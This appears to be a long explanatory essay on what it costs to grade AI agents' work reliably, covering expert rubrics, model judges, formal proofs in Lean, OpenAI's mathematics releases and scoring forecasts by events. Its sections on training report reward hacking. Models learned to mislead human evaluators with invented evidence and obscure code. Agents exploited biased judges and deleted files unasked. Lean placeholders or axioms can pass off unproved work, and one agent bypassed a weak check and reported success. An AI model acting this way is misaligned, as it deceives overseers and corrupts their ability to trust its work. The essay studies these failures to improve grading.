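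Gemini agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 criteria that the experts had marked independently. It passed 7 of the 535 criteria that the experts had failed and failed 4 of the 212 that they had passed. These errors accumulate over a task with several criteria. If they are independent, an attempt that meets all four of a task's criteria has a 0.981⁴, or 93%, chance of passing, so 7% of fully correct attempts would wrongly fail. An attempt that misses only one criterion has a 1.3% chance of wrongly passing.

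This 98.5% is not comparable with the 65.7% for GDPval's automatic grader, because that grader has to decide which of two reports is better, while Gemini only has to check, for example, whether an answer contains a particular ratio. The experts made the difficult decisions when they wrote the rubric. The accuracy test shows only that Gemini applies the rubric as they would, not that the rubric covers everything that matters. Agents deleted files in 36 of the benchmark's 30,720 runs, although they were never asked to. An agent that reported the right ratio but also deleted a client's file would pass unless the rubric included a criterion against it.

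Vidgen and colleagues don't report how long the rubrics took to write, so the following costs are assumptions. If one expert spends two and a half hours on a model answer and rubric, and a second spends an hour and a half redoing the task as a check, each task costs $600 at $150 an hour. Automatic marking adds an assumed 10 cents per attempt. If an expert instead judges every attempt afresh, a 1.82-hour task needs about half an hour of grading at GDPval's ratio, or $75 per attempt.

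| Attempts at the task | Fresh expert judgement of each | Rubric and automatic marking | Rubric cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75 | $600 | $600 |
| 8 | $600 | $601 | $75 |
| 64 | $4,800 | $606 | $9.48 |
| 320 | $24,000 | $632 | $1.98 |

Using a rubric costs more than judging each attempt afresh when there are fewer than eight attempts at a task, but far less for the hundreds that training involves. In APEX-Agents, eight agents each tried every task eight times, making 64 attempts per task. Judging all 30,720 attempts afresh would have taken about 15,000 hours. Other people can also reuse a published rubric. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of how agents use office software, graded its runs with Mercor's rubrics and a version of Mercor's judge.

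Longer rubrics move the break-even point. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes FrontierFinance, a benchmark of investment research with 11,543 expert-written rubric items for 220 questions, or about 52 each. At five minutes an item, one question's rubric would take more than four hours to write. Requiring an attempt to meet every item would also no longer work, because at Gemini's error rate a perfect answer would have only about a 37% chance of being marked as passing all 52. FrontierFinance instead scores the share of items met.

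### How a rubric's mistakes repeat

Experts can make the same mistakes when writing a rubric as when grading an attempt, but a mistake in the rubric affects every attempt at the task. If the expert who wrote the price-to-earnings task had calculated the answer from basic earnings per share instead of diluted, every attempt that followed the instructions would be a false fail, and every attempt that made the expert's mistake would be a false pass.

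If experts are wrong one time in ten under either system, grading 320 attempts at a task individually will produce about 32 wrong verdicts. Errors with no pattern will partly cancel out across the attempts. If the experts write rubrics instead, one task in ten will have the same error in all 320 attempts, and the other nine will have no such errors. Although the average error rate can be equal, the agent learns far more from the repeated mistake because the algorithm consistently rewards whatever the faulty rubric accepts.

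Mercor found minor problems in the prompt, rubric or other task data for 10% of the 96 tasks that experts redid. Redoing the tasks took about 130 hours, or nearly $20,000 at $150 an hour, roughly $2,000 for each faulty task found. Mercor then made the same kinds of correction in the rest of the benchmark. Once somebody corrects a rubric, a model can re-mark all the old attempts for a few cents each, whereas mistaken fresh judgements have to be found one at a time.

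### When training rewards what graders accept

As far as the papers describe, the agents whose work was graded in these benchmarks had not been trained to please the graders. Training agents on the graders' verdicts could change the work the graders see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the small models of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a second model to predict people's ratings, then rewards the first model for high predicted ratings.

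In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Wen and colleagues used two rating models for the questions, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The researchers could check correctness separately, using answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit and the full set of about 34 tests for each program.

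They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge each question and could earn up to $3 for it, or ten minutes and up to $9 for each program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the share of their work that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

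| | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rating model trained on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, rating model trained on chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training on ratings of similar arguments, the models gave answers that evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, and many wrong ones passed the three to five tests that evaluators wrote. The models had never trained on these evaluators' verdicts. They had learned to exploit an inexpensive imitation of human judgement, and the same tricks worked on people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

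The program results mean that a reviewer searching for false passes now catches 52 of 100 faulty programs, down from about 70, so each one caught costs about a third more. Training has made the other 48 look right, and a developer who trusts the reviewer will reward them again.

Rubrics have a similar weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a model judge a known bias. The judge scored each answer against its rubric, then added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a feature the researchers had chosen, such as praising itself. The researchers could then track the rubric score and the bonus separately during training. They tested four biases, in wording, format, tone and self-praise, on both medical questions and instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the model being trained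 learned to get the bonus, and the total score kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

The agent found the tone and wording biases early and self-praise later. Wang and colleagues conclude that it finds a bias sooner when the favoured feature tends to come with good answers. Such a bias is also harder for a developer to notice. Because Wang and colleagues planted the biases, the six-out-of-eight result doesn't show how often ordinary judges get exploited. They do cite other studies in which rubric-trained models learned to write at length or praise themselves. Better criteria would not necessarily help, because the fault here is in the judge, not the rubric. APEX-Agents' factual criteria probably leave less room for exploiting a biased judge than a criterion such as "clear and persuasive".

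Experts who compare finished work may have biases of the same kind. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that little is known about whether graders think like a paying client or go by appearances. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall results and did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 a prompt mostly about formatting checks, and its win rate rose by five points. Clients care about presentation, so this was partly a real improvement. But an agent trained on such verdicts could also earn reward by polishing a report whose figures are wrong.

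### What more careful grading would cost

One objection to Wen and colleagues' study is that the evaluators had too little time. They had three minutes, but reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed. The people who produced the correct answers had no time limit. Wen and colleagues accept that more capable evaluators might give different results, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest using more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations if agreement falls.

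More time and better tools would probably help, but the same study gives reasons to expect only limited improvement. The programmers could already run the code and write tests, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, yet judged them less accurately. The people who rated similar arguments had no time limit, and a model trained to imitate their ratings still rewarded misleading answers. GDPval's specialists took nearly two hours per task and still often disagreed, in part because they were also weighing style and layout.

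As with code audits, the main obstacle is the number of attempts. At GDPval's median-wage figure of $86 per judgement, a specialist could check 16 of a task's 320 training attempts for about $1,400. The reward for the other 304 would still come from a rubric or a model that imitates the specialist.

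## Machine-checked proofs for software and mathematics

Experts who grade AI work make mistakes, and paying for more of them helps only a little. For some tasks, developers can use a computer-checked proof instead. They write a *formal specification*, a statement in a logical language of what a program or theorem must satisfy. The agent submits its work with a proof that it meets the specification, and a program called a proof assistant checks the proof step by step. Unlike a set of tests, a proof covers every possible input.

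Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) have a small core program that rejects a proof if any step breaks one of a fixed set of logical rules. A person, a search program or a language model can write the proof, and developers who trust the core don't have to trust the author or even read the proof.

Suppose an agent writes a program that sorts numbers by inserting them one at a time into a new list. To prove that the result is always in order, the agent proves that an empty list is in order and that an ordered list stays in order when the program inserts another number. Together, these two facts cover lists of every length. If the program sometimes inserted a number one place too far along, the second fact would be false, and the core would reject any attempted proof of it.

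The weak point of a machine-checked proof is the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. The proof is trivial, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Adding requirements rules out the worst programs one by one.

| The specification requires | A bad program that satisfies it |
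|---|---|
| Output in order from smallest to largest | Returns an empty list |
| Also the same values as the input | Drops repeats, so 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3 |
| Also each value as often as in the input | Tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one |

The last specification allows only correct answers but sets no limit on running time. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so a program that tried a billion of them a second could run for 77 years. A proof assistant makes almost no mistakes about whether a program meets its specification, so nearly all of its false passes come from gaps like these in the specification.

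### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The usual baseline for human proof-writing is the proof of seL4, which Klein and colleagues published in 2009. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the memory and hardware on which all other programs rely. It has 8,700 lines of C, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), and the full proof development has some 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 23 for each line of C. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) puts the work at about 20 person-years.

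At $150 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, 20 person-years cost $6 million, or about $690 per line of C. At that rate, proving a 17-line patch like those in METR's maintainer study would cost about $11,700, compared with an estimated $75 for a maintainer to review it. The per-line figure is only a rough guide, since part of the seL4 work went into frameworks and libraries. CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed fewer lines of proof, about 32,000 for 6,000 lines of compiler code. But *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) still attributes the rarity of verified software to the cost of hand-written proofs.

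Larger programs may take disproportionately more effort to verify. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* cites a study of seL4 and other large proof projects which suggests that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so doubling the statement would quadruple the proof. A task that takes twice as long does not necessarily need a specification twice as long, but if it does, the effort of proving the result correct would grow much faster than the effort of doing the task.

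### What AI provers achieve

AI has made proofs much cheaper to produce, although success rates depend heavily on the verification tool. DafnyBench tests whether a model can fill in the hints that a verifier needs to check 782 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the starting success rate was 68%, achieved by Claude 3 Opus. By June 2026, *AxDafny* (2026), an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached 92.7%.

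Writing both the program and its proof is harder. The largest benchmark for this has more than 12,000 specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that at least one of the models tested solved 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 26.8% in Lean. Dafny passes much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while a Lean user has to supply the steps. Dafny's users must therefore trust a larger piece of software than Lean's core.

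The low Lean figures are already out of date. Gemini 3 Flash had solved 7.8% of a separate set of 77 algorithm problems in Lean. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a system that splits a proof into smaller parts, later solved 62.3% of the same set.

Most of these tasks involve a single function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 whole repositories, which together have 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. A repository counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification, since any unproven one leaves room for a bug. The best agent solved 27 repositories, and ten were not solved by any agent. Most failures were in specifications that tie several modules together. The agents tried to prove each specification separately when they needed to build a shared library of intermediate results.

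Agents have gone further with expert guidance. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel. The work took 102 days from the first idea to the finished proof, including building a new framework for reasoning about the hardware. The estimate in the table is based on an assumed eight hours of work by each researcher on each of those days, and excludes the cost of computing.

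| | seL4, by hand | xv6, with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code verified | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof | about 200,000 | about 1.6 million |
| Human work | about 20 person-years | up to 204 person-days |
| Labour cost at $150 an hour | $6 million | $245,000 |
| Labour cost per line of code | $690 | $37 |

The two proofs establish different things. The xv6 proof models the machine in much greater detail, which accounts for some of its length, but it does not show that one process cannot leak data to another. Still, *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates a similar fall in cost. It describes agents writing security software in the verifiable language Ada/SPARK and estimates that this kind of assurance became 20 to 40 times cheaper.

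The xv6 proof also uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which would have crashed it. If finding them had been the only aim, each would have cost about $22,000 in labour, about three times the $7,500 cost of a false pass in the earlier random-audit example. But the finished proof also rules out any further bug that would violate the theorem, whereas a random audit gives no assurance about the code it didn't cover.

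### Cheaper proofs still need a good specification

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing AI agents took five weeks to build a verified system, from the application down to a chip design. Its author notes that AI has reduced the work of producing proofs but not, by itself, the work of establishing that they can be trusted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a similar experience. They never had to inspect the 1.6 million lines of proof, but they designed much of the structure and the intermediate specifications, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

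Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem covers what appears on the console. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the only output the system can produce is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem doesn't require any output, so a kernel that did nothing would satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfies the weak sorting specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out, and they ran the system in an emulator and saw that it does respond.

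The theorem also depends on a formal model of how the processor behaves, and a mistake in that model can make a valid proof irrelevant to the real machine. During the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the processor model they had taken from the RISC-V standards body.

*The Prover Is the Judge* gives examples of software that was wrong despite a complete proof. In one, the agent swapped two fields while deriving encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The verifier accepted every proof and the opening handshake worked, but the first encrypted packet failed in a test against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. In another, an encoder was correct for only one set of parameters. The SSH example suggests that even verified code should be tested against independently written software.

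Slow programs can also pass verification, as in the sorting example. AxDafny produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When its developers translated those programs into Python and ran the original tests, six passed, 44 took too long and two used too much memory. The translation may have made some programs slower, so 46 failures out of 52 probably overstates the problem. None failed by returning a wrong answer, the kind of error the specifications were meant to exclude.

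An expert's time to read the specifications is now a large part of the price. Each Vero repository has about 63 specifications on average. If reading one takes ten minutes, an expert needs about ten and a half hours per repository, which costs roughly $1,570 at $150 an hour. Over 320 training attempts, that is about $4.90 per attempt, in the same range as the cost of a rubric. Reading the specification is also not always much less work than reading the code. The simplest abstract specification of seL4 has about 3,000 lines, almost a third as many as the kernel itself.

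Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification by hand but missed several errors, which they found by also accepting proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that their own reference program violated it. Such proofs expose specifications that are too strict, which would cause false fails, but not ones that are too loose. For example, a correct sorting program satisfies the sorting specification that allows an empty list, so neither proof is possible. To find that fault, somebody has to think of a bad program and show that it passes.

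### Using a proof checker as the training grader

Because checking a proof needs no human judgement, developers can use a proof assistant to grade every attempt in training. This gives the agent a reason to look for the easiest way to get a proof accepted. Lean lets users write `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof and add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. A grader that doesn't check for these would accept a program "proved" with either. Lean also lets programmers have one piece of code run in place of another, so an agent could prove that a simple function is correct and then have the computer run something else.

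Ye and colleagues block these routes. Their grader copies only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a clean version of the repository and rejects unapproved axioms, while a set of rules and a language model check for subtler tricks. The language model can make mistakes, so the complete grader is less reliable than Lean's core. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an agent that bypassed a weak check and reported success, and concludes that "an agent can only achieve what it receives feedback on".

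Formal specifications do make it easy to build decorrelated episodes. A developer could take the complete sorting specification, delete the requirement that the output contain the input's values, and train on what is left. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. Running it once on the list 2, 1 would show that it violates the complete specification, so nobody would need to audit the code. Failing to prove that a program meets the complete specification would not show that the program is wrong, because a correct program can have a proof that the agent didn't find. Like other built episodes, these cover only flaws that the developer already knows about.

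### OpenAI's mathematics releases

The largest experiment with AI-written proofs has been in mathematics. OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in the summer of 2026 and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts from a model it had not made public.

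OpenAI's 722 AI-generated math manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes, based on OpenAI's description, that only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Somebody has to read the written arguments for the rest.

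Readers soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated one argument and the construction on which two other papers relied. The company also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that counts only known faults.

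The true share is probably much higher. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes running OSVerify, an AI refereeing tool, on eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems. The tool found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and OpenAI's internal review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects a similar pattern across the October release. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that he told Scientific American most results will be correct or fixable, but some proofs will contain possibly serious errors. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

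Asking another language model to review a written proof is not an adequate replacement for checking it in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a mathematician who used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof and OpenAI's coding agent Codex to review it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. The four favourable reviews were weak evidence that the proof was correct, presumably because the reviewers missed the same kinds of error.

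### A valid proof of a different statement

A result with a Lean proof can still differ from the result in the paper. One of OpenAI's manuscripts, HyperbolicObstruction, requires a simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents) to be two-dimensional. The Lean version leaves out that requirement, as *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out and OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. If a theorem claims that an object with certain properties exists, a version that requires fewer properties is easier to prove and may already be known.

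A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof when the theorem is the same. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) use the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. When they asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, it found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof of the theorem, so anyone who took the Lean result as a check on the written argument would have approved a mistake.

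Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. One bound stated in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a quantity using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the Lean proof uses *m* + 5, which establishes a weaker bound. A later estimate and the argument for it also differ from the paper. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

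Whether Lean provides the right label depends on the intended outcome. The Lean proof is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has a paper from which mathematicians can learn the argument.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Researchers who formalise theorems regularly find such mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean, reviewed the translations, and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the translations. They also found that seven other theorems were false as published, usually because a trivial assumption was missing.

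AI translation can do well by comparison. *Paper2Lean* (2026) translated and proved 494 items from 20 papers, and four experts judged 473 of them faithful to the source. Lean had also accepted the proofs of the other 21.

Wrong problem statements and answers are also common in mathematics that nobody has formalised. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems, graded by a program that compares a model's final answer with a stored one. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all the problems. If a stored answer is wrong, the program fails every correct attempt.

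| Collection | Mistakes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Annals theorems, formalised by hand | 11 statements | 22% |
| Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements | 511 corrections | about 14% |
| 494 items formalised by Paper2Lean | 21 items | 4% |
| FrontierMath, not formalised | Not applicable | 42% |

These rates show that several careful groups of experts made mistakes in a substantial share of their problems. They can't be used to rank the methods, because the people checking each collection looked for different faults and put in different amounts of effort, and some of the Formal Conjectures corrections may concern the same statement.

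False passes can be far more common among solved problems than among all problems. Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 1,000 formal statements of open problems, 100 are wrong, and the errors make 50 of those easy to prove. If an agent can prove those 50 but only 1% of the 900 correct statements, it will announce 59 solutions, of which 85% are false passes. If it can also prove 40% of the correct statements, it will announce 410 solutions, of which 12% are false passes. The effect is therefore strongest for the hardest problems, where announced solutions attract the most attention.

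Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. Their argument is about the worst case, and Paper2Lean's result suggests that translation usually works for ordinary papers. But an expert still has to find the exceptions.

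### Refereeing compared with formalisation

Experts usually need months or years to review a major mathematical result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Journals generally don't pay referees, so the labour has no market price. If each manuscript took 40 hours to read and referees were paid $150 an hour, reading all 722 manuscripts once would cost $4.3 million and take more than 14 person-years.

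Long proofs are more expensive to check. In late October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof of part of another famous problem, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the proof until a committee of five physicists is convinced that it is correct. At a page an hour, each reader would need about seven months of full-time work, worth $172,000. Some of the October manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician quotes a senior colleague who, as a journal editor, would have thrown one of them "straight into the bin".

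Formalisation used to be slower. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, writes that it was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof, and that GPT-6 Astra needed only another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

OpenAI gives no price for those 17 hours, but reports that the search for the proof used about 130 billion output tokens. If formalisation used tokens at the same hourly rate, it would have needed about 25 billion, or roughly $380,000 at the earlier price of $15 per million. This estimate could easily be several times too high, since the search ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once. Formalising an ordinary manuscript should cost much less.

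An expert then has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, because a mistake in any definition changes what the theorem means. *LeanReviewBench* describes a project on Brownian motion, the random movement of particles, whose main theorem depends on 227 items. A tool called Lean Compass picks out 14 of them for a person to check. At 15 minutes each, reading those 14 takes three and a half hours and costs $525, while reading all 227 would take 57 hours and cost about $8,500. The saving is only worthwhile if the tool doesn't leave out a definition that contains a mistake.

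Lean produces labels sooner than referees do, which matters as much as price to an AI company that wants them. But referees can judge things that Lean cannot, such as whether a result is new and whether anyone can follow the argument.

### Which parts of a long task a specification can cover

Suppose a clinic asks an agent to build a website for booking appointments, a job that would take a programmer several weeks. Parts of it have precise requirements. The specification can require that the parser for appointment files always reads back the same appointment that was saved, that the access rules never let a receptionist's account retrieve a doctor's notes, and that the booking protocol never gives two patients the same slot, even if they click at the same moment. Vero already includes parsers, security-critical code and protocols for distributed systems.

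Even these rules can be incomplete. The access rule stops a receptionist from reading the notes but not from inferring their contents, for example from which specialist the patient sees next. A booking system that never confirms any appointment satisfies the rule against double bookings, so the specification must also require that a request for a free slot eventually succeeds. The xv6 theorem guarantees neither that information never leaks nor that the system keeps making progress.

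Nobody can write a specification for whether the clinic's patients will find the website useful. A developer could require that booking take no more than three clicks, and prove that it does, but a three-click booking process can still be confusing. The rule would be another imperfect training grader. The clinic may also change its mind after seeing the first version, and then the developer has to revise the specification and the agent has to repair the proofs.

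Proofs can therefore label only part of such a task. Suppose the website has ten parts, each with an independent 5% chance of a hidden fault. About 40% of attempts will contain at least one fault (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the agent proves three parts correct against complete specifications, about 30% still will (1 − 0.95⁷). Finding the faults in the other seven parts requires another kind of judgement, such as an expert audit or a debate between AI systems about arguments that nobody can formalise.

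## Forecasts scored by the events themselves

Developers can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome, without an expert or a proof. Suppose an agent forecasts a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March. In April, the developers look up what the bank did. The agent had no influence on the bank, so it can't earn reward by making bad work look convincing, as the models in Wen and colleagues' study did.

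The developers still need a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a reward, and some rules would teach the agent to exaggerate. If the reward is the probability the agent gave to whatever happened, a forecast of a 70% chance that the bank will cut earns 0.7 if the bank cuts and 0.3 if it doesn't. An agent that believes this forecast expects a reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for reporting it, but 0.70 for claiming to be certain of a cut.

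Under a *proper scoring rule*, an honest probability earns the highest expected reward. If every other report earns less, the rule is strictly proper. The best-known example is the Brier score, which gives a reward of −(*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% earns −0.09 if the bank cuts and −0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *q*, the average penalty for stating *p* is

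*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The agent's forecast doesn't affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *p* = *q*. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast of 70%, 0.25 for a forecast of 90% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

The logarithmic score, which gives ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, is also strictly proper. The 70% forecast earns −0.36 or −1.20. The logarithmic penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. This may be why the forecasting company Mantic reports steadier training with the Brier score in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. The choice makes little difference to overall accuracy. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*,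 trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with five different proper rules. The model's average Brier penalty on new questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165 with either the Brier or the logarithmic score as the reward.

When the training algorithm compares attempts at the same question, it often divides their rewards by how widely those rewards vary. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can change which probability the agent learns to report, even under a proper score. Suppose the true chance is 80% and the agent's forecasts cluster around 80%. A small change in the forecast then alters the Brier penalty four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the variation cancels that difference, so the agent learns as if the chance were 94% (odds of 16 to 1) instead of 80% (4 to 1). In the AlphaBet experiments, leaving out the division improved the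 probabilities and barely changed how often the agent's favoured outcome was right.

### One event says little about one forecast

A strictly proper score rewards honesty only on average. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ideal label for a forecast is a probability, but each event provides only a single draw from it.

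Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and an honest agent forecasts 70% while another forecasts 60%. The 60% forecast gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The honest agent's average advantage is 0.01 per event, but the standard deviation of the difference in scores is about 0.09. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 340 independent events.

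Developers therefore can't tell from one event whether a particular forecast was a false pass. If a model acting as judge approves a well-argued forecast of 70% and the event doesn't happen, the argument may still have been sound. Over several hundred events, developers can find out whether the forecasts the judge prefers are better, so events are more useful for auditing the judge than for correcting its individual verdicts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cautions that training on single outcomes can lead models to rationalise whatever happened.

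### Training on events that are already over

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoided waiting by using events whose outcomes they could look up but the model could not.

The model was Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All the events it was trained to forecast took place after its original training data ended. Software wrote yes-or-no questions from news published before a cutoff date. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then read later news and recorded what had happened, without seeing the forecasts. The questions resolved within days to several weeks.

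Training used 5,120 questions in batches of 32, which made 160 updates. The model made four forecasts for each question, and the algorithm reinforced those with a better logarithmic score than the average of the four. Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on later events, including questions people had written for the forecasting website Metaculus. The table gives average Brier penalties, so lower is better.

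| Forecaster | 293 Metaculus questions | 500 questions written by software |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.198 |

The trained model beat one seven times its size, but the untrained model had scored hardly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. According to Bosse and colleagues, about 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve as yes. If the test questions resolved yes at that rate, answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning that most of the events people ask about don't happen.

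Mantic's result is harder to explain that way. Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 past questions and tested it on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Giving every question the same probability, based on how often earlier questions had resolved as yes, would score 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading models in the comparison.

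Labels of this kind are cheap. Bosse and colleagues built a system that writes questions and later looks up the answers. An expert who checked 100 of its answers found four mistakes, two of them on questions the system should have cancelled. Checking took 13 minutes per question, or about $33 at $150 an hour. At that rate, resolving all 5,120 Future-as-Label questions by hand would cost roughly $166,000, though software presumably does it for far less.

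However, the software tends to treat a lack of search results as evidence that nothing happened. The Gemini agents made this mistake when Bosse and colleagues asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. A forecaster trained on many labels with this error would learn to predict "no" for obscure events.

### Live training with next-day rewards

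In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on events whose outcomes nobody could look up yet. At 20:00 each day, agents searched the web and gave probabilities for 500 events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The system stored each attempt, including the searches. At 20:30 the next day, it looked up the outcomes, filled in the Brier rewards and updated the models.

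Han and colleagues ran this loop for eight days with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy and Brier scores generally improved from day to day. On a separate daily test, some of the trained agents also beat GPT-5.4 with web search. The experiment shows that live training works, but not that it works better than training on past events, because it did not include a model trained that way for the same time. The agents could also read prediction-market odds, so an agent could have improved its score by learning to find and copy those odds without becoming a better forecaster.

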